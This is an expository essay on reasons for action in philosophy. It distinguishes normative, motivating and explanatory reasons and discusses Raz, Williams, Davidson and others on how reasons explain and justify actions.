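# Normative reasons: how they explain actions and how they serve to judge them

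## What kinds of reason for action are there?

In philosophy, a reason for action is something that bears on why a person should act in a certain way, or on why they did. The topic belongs mainly to ethics and the philosophy of action. Most philosophers who work on it distinguish the reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which people act, and many add a third group, the reasons that explain why an action took place. The groups are easy to confuse because one fact can belong to all three.

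The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. We can ask whether there was a reason for her to do it, what her reason was, and what explains her action. In the simplest version of the case, the tax will reduce obesity in children, and that fact favours the tax. If she introduced the tax with that in mind, the same fact was also her reason, and we can cite it to explain what she did. All three questions then have the same answer, so there is little need to distinguish them.

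Suppose instead that the Chancellor is corrupt, and introduces the tax because it will bring business to her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. The tax still reduces obesity, so there is still a good reason for her to introduce it, but she does not act for that reason. Her reason is the benefit to her husband's company, which does not count in favour of the tax for her as Chancellor.

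Shakespeare's Othello shows that the third question can have a different answer from the other two. Iago persuades Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. In fact she has been faithful. Whether or not infidelity could ever favour a killing, there was none here, so nothing of the kind Othello had in mind favoured what he did. He acted in the light of Desdemona's supposed betrayal, and when he deliberates he thinks about what she has done, hardly at all about his own beliefs. But a betrayal that never happened seems unable to explain the killing. The fact that Othello believed she had betrayed him explains it. So the answer to the first question is "none", the answer to the second is a falsehood, and the answer to the third is a truth about Othello's mind.

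These cases illustrate the three standard terms. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of someone doing something. A *motivating reason* is the consideration someone acts on, whether or not it is a good one. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains why someone did what they did, whether or not they had it in mind.

People can have a normative reason without the matching motivating reason, or the reverse. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines jumping into a canal because he wrongly believes he has a reason to jump. His belief gives him a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If he has also failed to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate him because he does not know about the ice.

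A reason can explain an action without being a normative or motivating reason for it. Maria Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, describes Fred, who gives a lot of money to charity. His generosity may well explain why he gives, but it is not his motivating reason, since a generous man thinks about the people who need the money and does not usually count his own generosity as a reason to help them. Alvarez also describes Angie, who missed a party because she forgot about it. Her forgetting explains her absence, but she had no motivating reason to stay away.

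Alvarez also warns against picturing the three kinds as three sorts of thing, because the same fact can play all three roles. A drop in temperature can be a reason for her to bring her tulips indoors, the reason for which her neighbour, Mrs B, brought hers in, and the reason why Alvarez's tulips, which she left outside, died. On this view, a reason is normative, motivating or explanatory only in relation to the particular thing it favours, prompts or explains.

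English marks the differences fairly well. Daniel Fogal, in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, pairs each kind of reason with a sentence pattern. "The fact that it's raining is a reason to stay inside" states a normative reason, and it can be true even if everybody goes out. "Rachel's reason for going into law is that it pays well" states a motivating reason, and it is true only if Rachel is going into law. "The fact that Jim quit is one reason why he's broke" states an explanatory reason, and it is true only if Jim quit and is broke.

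Philosophers differ in their technical vocabulary. Some use "motivating reason" for the psychological fact that explains an action, such as the fact that Othello believed Desdemona unfaithful. Others prefer "operative reason" for the consideration that the agent acted on. Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, reviews these usages and recommends calling all three candidates "reasons for action", because she thinks that denying the name to any of them only creates confusion.

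### Facts that count in favour

People cite all sorts of things as reasons. Your birthday, the weather and your wish to see red squirrels might each be a reason to visit the Isle of Wight. But you can easily restate each as a clause beginning with "that": that it is your birthday, that the weather will be fine, that you want to see squirrels. This is one ground for the usual view that normative reasons are facts. A stronger ground is that only what is the case can favour anything. If the weather will be foul on Sunday, fine weather is no reason to go then, however firmly you expect it.

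This view requires only a minimal notion of a fact. The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz defined a fact in 1975 as whatever one can pick out with the words "the fact that …", a definition that appears in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Philosophers who disagree about whether facts are true propositions or pieces of the world can mostly accept this definition.

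A normative reason need not settle anything. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone in the room is a reason to keep quiet. Each is a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts for or against an action to some extent and that other reasons can outweigh or otherwise defeat. The *deontic status* of an action is its standing once everything is in: whether it is required, permitted or forbidden, all things considered. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, you ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, you may tell it, though you do not have to. (How reasons combine to produce such a verdict is a hard question, and the talk of weight may be no more than a metaphor.)

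Reasons can also be *objective*, which means they depend on the facts, or *subjective*, which means they depend on the agent's beliefs. Objective reasons are roughly those a well-informed adviser would bring up. Suppose Sam orders a gin and tonic but, without his knowing, the glass in front of him contains petrol. He has no objective reason to drink it, but his reasonable belief that it is a gin and tonic makes it reasonable for him to take a sip. Objective reasons matter most when we advise people or deliberate ourselves, because we then want to know what the facts support. Subjective reasons have more to do with whether someone was rational or to blame. Without a qualifier, "normative reason" usually means an objective one.

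Sam can have a subjective reason that is not a motivating reason, although both depend on how things look to him. If he gets a phone call and leaves the glass untouched, he had a subjective reason to drink, but it did not motivate any action.

### Guiding, evaluating, explaining

Philosophers began discussing reasons in this sense, as things one can count, fairly recently. Plato and Aristotle wrote about practical reasoning, and in the eighteenth century David Hume and Immanuel Kant took opposed views of how far Reason, the faculty, can guide and justify conduct. In the past sixty years or so, attention has moved to particular reasons. In the philosophy of mind, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this change to the idea that intentional actions are actions done for reasons. That idea is connected with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), and Donald Davidson then defended it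 openly in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). In ethics, the interest came from the worry about whether everybody has a reason to do what morality demands.

Davidson began his paper by asking how a reason relates to an action when it explains the action by giving the agent's own reason for it. As Hieronymi reads him, his answer was that such a reason also causes the action, and this led many philosophers to think of reasons for action as beliefs and desires. Many others thought of reasons as considerations in favour of acting, such as the cost of a theatre ticket or the importance of an election. The two groups were using one word for what look like very different things. (Whether the reasons that explain actions must be states of mind is a dispute that turns largely on cases like Othello's.)

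Joseph Raz, in *Reasons*, describes what he takes to be the common view that normative reasons have a dual role. They are normative in that they guide decisions and actions and give a basis for evaluating them. The Chancellor can use the fact about child obesity to decide whether to introduce her tax, and a voter can use it years later to judge whether she was right. Reasons are explanatory in that, when someone acts for a purpose, the reason for the action as that person sees it explains the action. The qualification "as the agent sees things" is needed because Othello's purpose explains what he did even though the reason he thought he had did not exist.

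The word "explain" can mislead here, because a reason may explain why someone acted or why someone *ought* to act, whether or not they do. If a man ought to exercise because he is overweight, his weight helps to explain why he ought to, even if he never exercises. Angie's forgetting explains why she was not at the party, but it has no bearing on whether she ought to have gone. Sometimes one fact explains both what someone ought to do and what they do. In another of Alvarez's examples, a nurse tells Jess that she ought to fast because she has an operation the next day, and when a friend invites Jess to dinner, Jess explains that she is fasting for the same reason.

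The question "why should I?" can be read in two ways. Artūrs Logins, in *Normative Reasons*, points out that someone who asks why dolphins are mammals may be unsure whether they are and want an argument, such as that they are warm-blooded, or may accept that they are and want an explanation, such as their evolutionary history. Someone who asks why they should give up smoking could likewise want to be convinced, or could already be convinced and want to understand the case better. Logins builds on this to propose that a normative reason is an appropriate answer to a "why should I?" question, on either reading. One merit of this theory is that it unites two uses of reasons, working out what to do and understanding why one ought to do it.

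### One notion or two meanings

If reasons can explain "oughts" as well as actions, perhaps all any reason does is explain. This view is attractive because it gives the word "reason" a single meaning. Fogal defends a version in which every reason helps to explain something, and the kinds differ in what they explain, how they explain it, and what does the explaining. Motivating reasons explain actions and attitudes. Normative reasons explain normative facts, although philosophers who hold this view disagree about which ones. John Broome thinks a normative reason helps to explain why someone ought to do something, Stephen Finlay thinks it helps to explain why doing it would be good, and Fogal thinks it helps to explain why there is any support for doing it at all.

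Raz thinks that this leaves something out. A weak-willed person may act for a reason that he knows to be the lesser one. He is not doing what he ought to do, but his reason is still a genuine one, and it explains his action because it was able to motivate him, as normative reasons can. That ability does not seem to depend on the reason's helping to explain an "ought". Raz also argues that two situations can differ in their reasons without differing in what you ought to do. When there are no reasons for or against an action, it is neither true that you ought to do it nor true that you ought not to. The same holds when there are genuine reasons on both sides and neither side outweighs the other.

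The second argument seems weaker than the first, because Broome can say that the two situations need different explanations even though the verdict is the same. Fogal's version seems to avoid both arguments, since an outweighed reason still gives the action some support and so can explain why there is some. Raz's answer to moves of roughly this sort is that saying a fact explains why it favours an action comes close to saying that the fact explains itself, and that there must be reasons in a sense that does not come from explanation before there is any favouring to explain. A defender of Fogal would deny that a reason is the same thing as the support it provides. Fogal compares reasons and support to pleasures and pleasure, or lights and light, where the first are sources of the second. It is hard to see what would settle this without a fuller theory of what favouring is.

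Raz concludes that "reason" has two meanings, one normative and one explanatory. In one of his examples, a man named Jamie believes something because of hypnosis. The hypnosis is the reason why Jamie has the belief, but it is not a reason *for* the belief, since it does not suggest that the belief is true.

Jonathan Dancy seems to take the opposite view in *Practical Reality* (2000). He denies that motivating reasons and good reasons are two sorts of reason, and writes that there are just "two questions that we use the single notion of a reason to ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). We call a reason "motivating" as a reminder that we are discussing what moved the agent, and "normative" when we are asking whether it was a good reason. On this reading, the fact about child obesity is the same kind of reason in the Chancellor's deliberations as in her biography.

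Dancy and Raz disagree less than these slogans suggest. Dancy's claim is about an agent's reasons for acting, and it does not obviously extend to hypnosis, or to the heat that is the reason why an engine failed. Raz quotes Dancy with approval on the point that the same fact can be a normative reason for an action and the reason why someone did it. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "reason". Raz does not think it a coincidence that one word has both meanings. His thesis of the "normative/explanatory nexus" is that a normative reason must be able to explain the action it favours, and must be able to do so because it is a normative reason.

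## How can a fact that favours an action also explain why someone did it?

Raz started his nexus from an argument by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams (1979) argued that if there are reasons for action, people must sometimes act for those reasons, and that when they do, the reasons must figure in some correct explanation of what they did. They need not figure in every correct explanation. Party politics may also explain the Chancellor's tax, but the fact about child obesity can still explain it.

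People often do what they have a reason to do by accident, or for some other reason, as the corrupt Chancellor did. Williams requires only that if a fact is a reason to do something, someone could do it for that reason, and the fact would then help to explain why they did it.

Raz thinks this requirement is too weak, because almost any fact can help to explain some action in the right circumstances. Suppose he is in the mountains, where the air pressure is low, and he gives someone a copy of his book because he promised to. The promise explains why he hands over the book, and the low pressure might also explain something about his conduct, perhaps how slowly he does it. But he recognises the promise as a reason before he acts and thinks it makes handing over the book sensible, whereas the pressure affects him whether or not he knows about it and whatever he thinks of it. Raz therefore requires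 that every normative reason be able to explain the action it favours as a fact whose recognition motivated the agent to act and guided him while he acted.

Facts can explain actions in two ways, and the same fact can explain in both. If a climber turns back because she knows the air is too thin for her, she acts on the low pressure just as Raz acts on his promise.

### From the fact to the action

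Raz connects the fact to the action in four steps, which develop a remark by Williams about a son whose father makes a stirring speech in favour of joining the army. The speech might convince the son that he has a reason to enlist and make him keen to do so, even though he has not thought the matter through. Williams says this is the wrong kind of connection, because the son should become motivated because he believes he has the reason, and he should believe it because he is "considering the matter aright".

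Raz's first step is to require that the agent believe the fact that is the reason and see it as a reason. For example, Raz believes he promised the book and treats the promise as a reason to hand it over. An unrelated belief might also make him hand it over, but not reliably or rationally.

The second step is that Raz must acquire or keep his belief that he promised rationally, and the promise itself must explain why he has that belief. Normally it does, because he remembers making the promise. But if he had completely forgotten it, and a hypnotist who knew nothing about it persuaded him that he had promised, his belief would be true but the promise would not explain it.

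The third step is to conclude that the promise helps explain the action, because it helps explain the belief that motivated the action.

Finally, awareness of the reason must guide the action as well as start it. Raz compares this to negative feedback, the process by which a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. We monitor what we are doing, usually without noticing, and we correct it or give up if it goes off course. If Raz arrives with the book and finds that the person has moved to another office, he goes to the other office. (Kieran Setiya has suggested that guidance also deals with deviant causal chains, in which a belief and desire produce the right movement by a fluke.)

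The third step is the hardest to defend. If one fact explains a second, and the second explains a third, the first does not always explain the third. The fact that there is a tree in Raz's garden explains why he believes there is one. But if that belief then leads him to panic that the tree will fall and kill him on his birthday, the fact that the tree is there need not explain his panic. People also act intentionally on false beliefs, when there is no corresponding fact to explain the action, so perhaps the belief is also enough to explain the action when it is true.

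Raz concedes that citing the belief alone can explain an action and show that it was intentional, but he replies that we explain it better if we include the reason. When we act for a purpose, we aim to act for an adequate reason, and if there was no such reason, the action has failed in its own terms. If someone says that Raz is rushing to his office because he believes he promised to meet a student there, we still don't know whether he did promise. Raz seems right that we often want to know this. It is less clear that knowing whether an action succeeded in its own terms is part of knowing why it happened, and a critic could say that Raz has confused explaining an action with assessing it.

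Raz argues that a child can see a fact "as a reason", because people can use concepts correctly without being able to state the rules for using them. A child who understands that she has to do something because she promised already treats the promise as a reason. Raz is replying to the objection that seeing a fact as a reason is too demanding for a child, who can keep a promise without having the concept of a reason.

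### What Williams concluded

The son in Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. His family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams asks what his family could mean by saying that there is nevertheless a reason for him to enlist.

Williams distinguishes two ways of understanding a claim such as "Owen has a reason to enlist". On the *internal* interpretation, the claim is true only if enlisting would serve something in Owen's "subjective motivational set", which Williams calls S. On the *external* interpretation, it can be true whatever is in S.

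S includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value things, and none of these has to be selfish. Deliberation can change S. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would make for one, and someone who imagines a plan more vividly may stop wanting to carry it out. Desires that rest on false beliefs do not provide reasons. In Williams's example, a man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, but if he did drink it, the explanation would have the same form as if it had been gin.

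Suppose that sound deliberation from Owen's actual motives would never lead him to enlist. His family's claim must then be external, and Williams argues that it is very probably false. If family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be able to explain his enlisting. But the claim is meant to be true even while Owen has no motive to enlist, and only something that motivates people can explain what they do intentionally. So the explanation would have to depend on Owen's coming to *believe* that family honour is a reason.

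Williams grants that this belief would probably motivate Owen. But once Owen has it, he has a suitable motive in S, so an internal claim is also true of him. To defend the external claim, his family would have to say that Owen could reach the new motive by deliberating correctly, whatever his earlier motives were. If he could have reached it by sound deliberation from those earlier motives, he already had an internal reason. If he could not, Williams does not see what he could have deliberated from.

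Kantians reply that good deliberation may not depend on its starting point in this way. Perhaps anyone who reasons well enough will conclude that they should do what morality requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams later conceded that this was possible in principle but said it was up to Kantians to show it. So the argument's force depends largely on whether any of their attempts succeed.

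It is also unclear how far Williams's argument depends on the explanatory requirement. On the usual reading, Williams starts from the claim that reasons must be capable of motivating people. Stephen Finlay, in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks Williams starts from an analysis of what a normative reason is. On this analysis, to believe that a fact is a reason for you to act is just to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. If Finlay is right, someone can accept the explanatory requirement and avoid Williams's conclusion by rejecting the analysis.

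Raz does not assess Williams's argument, and he says that the contrast between internal and external reasons is more confusing than helpful. But his four steps show how he can accept the requirement without accepting the conclusion. They require only that it be possible for Owen to recognise the reason by using his rational powers, not that he already have a particular desire. Those powers might enable him to see the value of something he does not yet care about.

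Raz also thinks that reasons for action depend on value. On his account, as Ulrike Heuer (2023) summarises it in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, a reason to act is the fact that an available action has value, provided the agent can perform the action for that reason. If soldiering really had the value that Owen's family see in it, and Owen could come to appreciate that value, he would have a reason to enlist even though he now hates the idea. Williams would presumably ask how Owen could come to appreciate it by reasoning. Raz does not say, because he thinks we can understand the nexus without knowing what process leads from a fact to awareness of it and then to action.

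### Who has to be able to respond?

In *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011), Raz made the nexus part of what it is to be a reason. He wrote that a fact can be a reason only if we can respond to it using our rational powers. In *Raz on Reasons, Reason, and Rationality* (2013), Ruth Chang accepts the nexus but thinks Raz put the condition in the wrong place.

Suppose a stove is at 150°F. People feel pain when they touch things at about 135°F or above, so the stove's temperature is a reason for us not to touch it. If our pain threshold were 175°F, it would not be, so reasons depend on what kind of creature we are. Chang adds that a rational agent is one who recognises and follows the considerations that count for creatures of their kind. This explains how reasons can guide rational people, so we do not have to include anyone's rational powers in our account of what a reason is.

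She also thinks Raz's condition gives the wrong answers about which reasons people have. He held that only facts we can in principle know can be reasons, and he applied the nexus to each agent separately. If an earthquake is about to devastate southern California, that seems to be a reason for you not to go there, even if you cannot know about it and have at most a premonition. If Hitler had been psychologically incapable of recognising the humanity of Jews as a reason not to murder them, Raz's condition would seem to imply that he had no such reason. Chang says he would still have had it, because the relevant ability is that of a human being without defects, not Hitler's own.

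Raz might answer the earthquake case by distinguishing two senses of "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a driver who is in her office while her car is several miles away. She can drive in the sense that she has the ability, but she cannot drive right now. In the first sense, you can respond to the coming earthquake, since you would stay away if you found out about it. The distinction does not seem to help with the Hitler case. Hitler knew that his victims were human beings but, on this supposition, lacked the ability to see that as a reason.

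It is also hard to say which abilities are rational powers. Chang compares two of Raz's tests. Under the first, an ability is a rational power if exercising it can be irrational in its own right; under the second, if nobody could be a person without it. Empathy passes the first test, because emotions can be out of proportion to what someone rationally believes, but it seems to fail the second, because sociopaths lack empathy and are still people. So whether a violent husband who cannot empathise has a reason to stop hitting his wife could depend on which test we use, which seems odd.

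### The surprise party

Mark Schroeder's example of Nate further challenges the nexus. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. His friends are waiting at his house to surprise him. That seems to be a reason for him to go home, and a friend who knew about the party could tell him there was a very good reason to go home without saying what it was. But Nate cannot go home *for the reason that* there is a surprise party there. He would have to know about the party, and then it would no longer be a surprise, so he would no longer have the reason.

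The distinction between ability and opportunity does not help here. You could learn about the earthquake and still have your reason to stay away, but if Nate learned of his reason, he would no longer have it.

One possible reply is that the party can motivate Nate indirectly. If he goes home because his friend advised him to, and the friend advised him to because of the party, then the party helps explain why he went. This may satisfy Williams's requirement, but it is harder to fit to Raz's steps, because Nate never sees the party as a reason. He believes only that there is some reason to go home. Williams discusses people who act this way because they trust an authority, and calls these cases secondary. In the basic case, people act on a particular consideration that they take to be a reason.

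The more common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the party is not a reason for Nate to go home. It may still make going home good for him, and it may be a reason for his friend to encourage him and for Nate to regret it later if he stays out. The fact that he would enjoy going home may be a reason to go, and he can act on that reason without spoiling the party. This reply suits Nate's case quite well, since the friend's remark could still be true if the very good reason is that Nate will enjoy himself.

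Ralph Wedgwood goes further and takes cases like Nate's to show that no single concept of a reason covers both the facts that determine what someone ought to do and the facts they should consider when deciding. Nate's party could then be a reason in one sense but not the other. If so, the nexus would hold for only one of the two concepts, and Raz could no longer say that it holds for every normative reason.

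Julia Markovits describes a real case that is sometimes grouped with Nate's. Captain Sullenberger landed an Airbus whose engines had lost all thrust, and everyone survived. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the potential loss of life, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. The danger to his passengers was a reason to land safely, so it seems a fact can be a reason for someone even if they would do better not to think about it. This is not much of a problem for Raz, because pilots can land planes in order to save lives, and on his account awareness of a reason can guide people even when they are not attending to it.

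### Reasons as premises

In *The Normative-Explanatory Nexus and the Nature of Reasons*, Hille Paakkunainen (2024) accepts the nexus in outline but argues that it should lead Raz to give up his view that reasons for action ultimately come from the value of the action. On her account, a fact is a normative reason because someone could use it as a premise in a certain kind of good reasoning. The actions that reasons favour may well be valuable, but their value is not ultimately why we have reasons to do them.

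Heuer's summary of Raz's view helps to show the attraction of treating reasons as premises. Raz's view has two parts, the value of the action and the agent's ability to act for the reason. It is not obvious why these belong together, since if value is what favours an action, it is unclear why it should stop favouring the action when nobody can act on it. If reasons are premises, the second part needs no separate condition, because a premise is already something that people can reason from. When they reason from it to an action, it explains what they did.

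Several philosophers defend the general idea. In *The Reasoning View*, Logins says roughly that a consideration is a normative reason for you to do something if and only if it could serve as a premise in good reasoning of yours towards doing it. He counts it in the theory's favour that it directly explains how normative reasons are connected to motivating reasons, which are the premises you did reason from.

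Paakkunainen's account also covers reasons for belief, and it can treat them like reasons for action because people reason their way to both beliefs and actions. Raz needs a separate account of reasons for belief, because there may be no value in believing truly that a lawn has 2,345,678 blades of grass, yet someone who had counted them would have an excellent reason to believe it.

Nate cannot reason well from the premise that a successful surprise party is waiting for him, because the premise becomes false once he believes it. So on this account, the party is not a reason for him to go home. Someone who feels strongly that the party is a reason will not like this account any better than Raz's.

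The main difficulty is to say what makes reasoning good. If good reasoning is reasoning that responds correctly to reasons, the account is circular. Some of its defenders appeal instead to virtue, and others to whether the attitudes involved are fitting. But an appealing alternative is to bring value back in. Chang asks why the fact that a medicine will cure your disease is a reason to take it rather than a reason not to, and answers that being cured is good. If the disease were your only escape from an agonising death, the same fact would be a reason not to take the medicine. She is arguing against Raz's attempt to explain all normativity in terms of reasons, but one could ask Paakkunainen the same question. Going from "this will cure me" to taking the medicine is good reasoning, and the natural explanation is that a cure would be good for you.

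### Why this and not that?

Even if a reason can explain the action it favours, it may favour other actions just as much. Raz held what he called "the basic belief", that people usually have several options their reasons support, and no option has more support than the rest. Jason Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, asks how reasons can explain what people do if this belief is true.

Bridges wanted to thank a neighbour for his kindness. He had time to bake a cake or buy a good bottle of wine, but not both. He baked the cake. Wanting to thank the neighbour seems to explain why he baked the cake, although it would have been an equally good reason to buy the wine.

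Raz describes a "rationalist" who thinks that we typically do something because we see the strongest reason for it. On this view, if Bridges had no more reason to bake than to buy wine, his baking the cake should be a mystery even to him. Raz rejects this because people constantly choose between options that are equally good, or that they cannot compare, without finding their choices mysterious. But he agrees that a complete explanation of an action must include why the agent did that rather than something else. Reasons often cannot explain this, so Raz infers that part of the explanation lies in the will. Reason leaves a range of acceptable options, and people choose among them as they feel inclined, sometimes because of an attachment that reason allows but does not require.

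Bridges thinks Raz should have given up the demand for a complete explanation of this kind. He imagines a woman who says she drove downtown to get a haircut. Asked why she did not take the train, she says the new timetable is inconvenient. Asked why the timetable is so bad, she blames the mayor's budget. All of this bears on why she drove, and we could go on to ask how the mayor got elected. We cannot say when the explanation is complete until we know what the questioner wanted to find out. If they wanted to know her reason for going, the explanation was complete when she mentioned the haircut.

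Bridges also argues that a reason for one action is not, in general, a reason against the alternatives. To act for a reason is to pursue some end, and there is usually more than one way to achieve an end. When he saw that a cake would be a suitable thank-you present, he did not learn of a reason against giving wine. With beliefs, by contrast, evidence that today is Sunday is also evidence that it is not Wednesday, because it cannot be both. Cake and wine are incompatible only because he is short of time. If his wish to thank the neighbour counted against everything other than baking a cake, it would also count against everything other than buying wine, including the cake, and so would cancel itself out.

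A rationalist might say that a careful person wants more than a reason in favour of an action, and tries to establish that it is justified overall. Bridges agrees that people often do this, but not that it requires showing that nothing else would be as good. Before baking, he considered whether it would interfere with anything else he cared about. He might have promised his wife not to use up the flour, or had a wrist injury that beating the mixture would make worse. Neither was true, and that was enough to show that baking was justified. The wine would have passed the same test. Even if he had looked for the best present, two could have tied.

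Raz's own remarks about explanation support Bridges here. In his paper on explanatory and normative reasons, Raz says that we can always add something useful to an explanation, and that we should be sceptical of talk of complete explanations. Raz could drop the word "complete" and claim only that, if someone asks why Bridges chose the cake, his wish to thank the neighbour doesn't answer the question, while the fact that he felt like baking might. Bridges does not have to deny this.

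They would still disagree about whether there must always be an answer. Bridges suspects that Raz is looking for a condition of the agent that exists before the action and guarantees what the agent will do. Perhaps there always is one, but we can know someone's reason without finding it. The nexus requires only that a reason be able to explain the action it favours. The wish to thank a neighbour can explain a gift of cake, even though on another afternoon it would have explained a gift of wine.

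## Are the reasons that explain actions facts or states of mind?

When Bridges baked a cake for his neighbour, his reason seems to have been that the neighbour had been kind to him. But the kindness could not have led him to bake anything unless he remembered it and wanted to show his gratitude. One might conclude that these states of mind explain the baking and were his real reasons, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *psychologism*. It dominated the philosophy of action for much of the twentieth century but is now a minority view. Philosophers often cite Donald Davidson's 1963 paper as its classic statement.

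### Beliefs and desires as causes

In the papers collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson argues that when we give someone's reason for an action, we also give its cause. His opponents, many of them influenced by the later Wittgenstein, thought that reasons explain actions in some other way. One of them, A. I. Melden, discussed a driver who raises his arm before a turn. We explain why he raised it by saying that he was signalling, and this looks like a fuller description of what he did rather than a report of an earlier event that caused it.

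Davidson agrees that reasons let us redescribe actions, but he does not think this is enough. On his account, a "primary reason" explains an action. It consists of a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, aesthetic principles and passing urges. If I flip a switch because I want to turn on the light, my primary reason consists of that desire and my belief that flipping the switch will turn on the light.

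A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose I flip the switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alert a prowler. Davidson thinks I have done one thing, which we can describe as flipping the switch or as alerting the prowler. My wish for light explains why I flipped the switch, but it is not my reason for alerting the prowler.

So far this is compatible with what Melden says. Davidson further claims that the primary reason causes the action. His main argument is that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Melden's driver had a reason to signal, but he might have raised his arm to wave to a friend. In another of Davidson's examples, you are poisoning Charles, and you want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of what you are doing, but perhaps only one of them led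 you to do it, and you could be wrong about which. If a reason only had to make sense of the action, you would be acting on both. Davidson's solution is that the reason you acted on is the one that caused you to act.

This argument is better seen as a challenge than as a proof, since there might be another account of "because" in "he did it because he wanted to save Charles pain". Carl Ginet offers one. He thinks that the intention you have while you act can settle which reason you are acting on, whether or not it caused the action. If you intend by this very act to end Charles's pain, then that is your reason. A defender of Davidson would ask what makes it true that you are acting *with* that intention, rather than merely having it while you act for some other reason. I don't think it is obvious which side is right.

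Davidson's opponents also objected that causes involve laws, and there is no law that people who want someone out of the way will poison him. Davidson replied that if one event caused another, some law must cover them, but it need not be stated in the words we used to describe them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, the laws that cover our actions may be about neurons or chemicals rather than wants or beliefs.

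### Deviant causes

A more serious difficulty is that the right beliefs and desires can cause the right result in the wrong way. Davidson takes an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. The shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted his victim dead and believed that shooting would achieve this, and this desire and belief did lead to the death. But it is doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that for an act to be intentional, events must roughly follow the agent's plan, which in this case did not include the pigs.

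Armstrong's suggestion does not help if things go wrong before the agent has done anything. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. Davidson's conditions are all met, because a pro attitude and a related belief have together caused the climber to loosen his hold. But he never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

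Davidson points out that the problem remains even if the climber's want and belief first cause him to want to loosen his hold, because this second want could also unnerve him. We can say that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", but Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is. Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, thinks that Davidson was right to despair and that his pessimism contains a valuable insight.

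Harry Frankfurt thought that an action differs from a mere happening because the agent guides the movement while it is going on, and that causal theorists were wrong to look for the difference in what came before. (Raz also requires that awareness of a reason guide the action throughout.) Frankfurt's view seems to give the right answer about the climber. If he had seen his companion find a foothold just as his grip began to fail, this would have made no difference to what his hands did, whereas someone letting go on purpose could have stopped. An agent can guide a movement without correcting it. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and does nothing, but the car is under his guidance because he is ready to intervene.

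Guidance might also help identify your reason for poisoning Charles. If you are acting to save him pain, you will presumably choose a painless poison and stop if you learn that he is about to recover. If you want him out of the way, the news that he is about to recover is a reason to hurry. How you would act in these circumstances is good evidence of which reason you are acting on, though not always conclusive, since you may be acting on both.

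Guidance may not let us do without causes. If a reason guides what I do, my awareness of it presumably makes me correct my movements when they go wrong, and "makes" sounds causal. My awareness could also produce the right correction by a fluke, for instance through another attack of nerves. So we may still need to require that it produce the correction in the right way.

In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Markus Schlosser thinks that for a mental state to cause a basic action in the right way, it must do so in virtue of its content, that is, because of *what* the agent wants or intends. A basic action is one that we do not do by doing something else, such as the movement we make in kicking a ball. The climber's attitudes make him nervous, and his nervousness causes his hands to open, but his hands do not open in response to what he wants. One could object that the content did matter, because the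 thought of dropping his companion unnerved him. I take it Schlosser would reply that the content explains the nervousness but not why it led to this particular movement.

Torbjörn Tännsjö objects that when he kicks a ball, his leg makes many movements that are not responses to the content of his wish to kick it. Schlosser replies that these movements are parts of the kick, so they do not come between the intention and the kick. The intention causes the kick as a whole, and the motor system controls the details without our awareness. This reply seems good, but it depends on our being able to separate the level of intentions from the level of nerves and muscles when we talk about action.

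Philosophers do not necessarily avoid the problem by giving up the causal theory. Some follow Anscombe in thinking that agents' special knowledge of what they are doing makes their actions intentional. Sarah Paul, in *Deviant Formal Causation*, argues that this view has deviant cases of its own, because we often have the same sort of knowledge of side effects that we foresee but do not intend. She takes this to support the causal theory.

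### Could a state of mind be a good reason?

Even if Davidson is right that beliefs and desires cause our actions, they might not be our reasons. Alvarez, following P. F. Strawson, distinguishes causing from explaining. A rise in pressure causes an explosion, but the *fact* that the pressure rose explains it. Similarly, a state of mind might cause me to run while my reason for running is that I am late. Hans-Johann Glock thinks the real conflict between Davidson and Wittgenstein's followers is over what reasons are. Davidson takes them to be states of believing and desiring, while his opponents take them to be *what* we believe or desire.

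The word "belief" can refer either to my believing that the temperature has dropped, which may be a state of mind, or to what I believe, which is something about the weather. So we can agree that Mrs B's reason for bringing in her tulips was one of her beliefs without agreeing that it was a state of mind.

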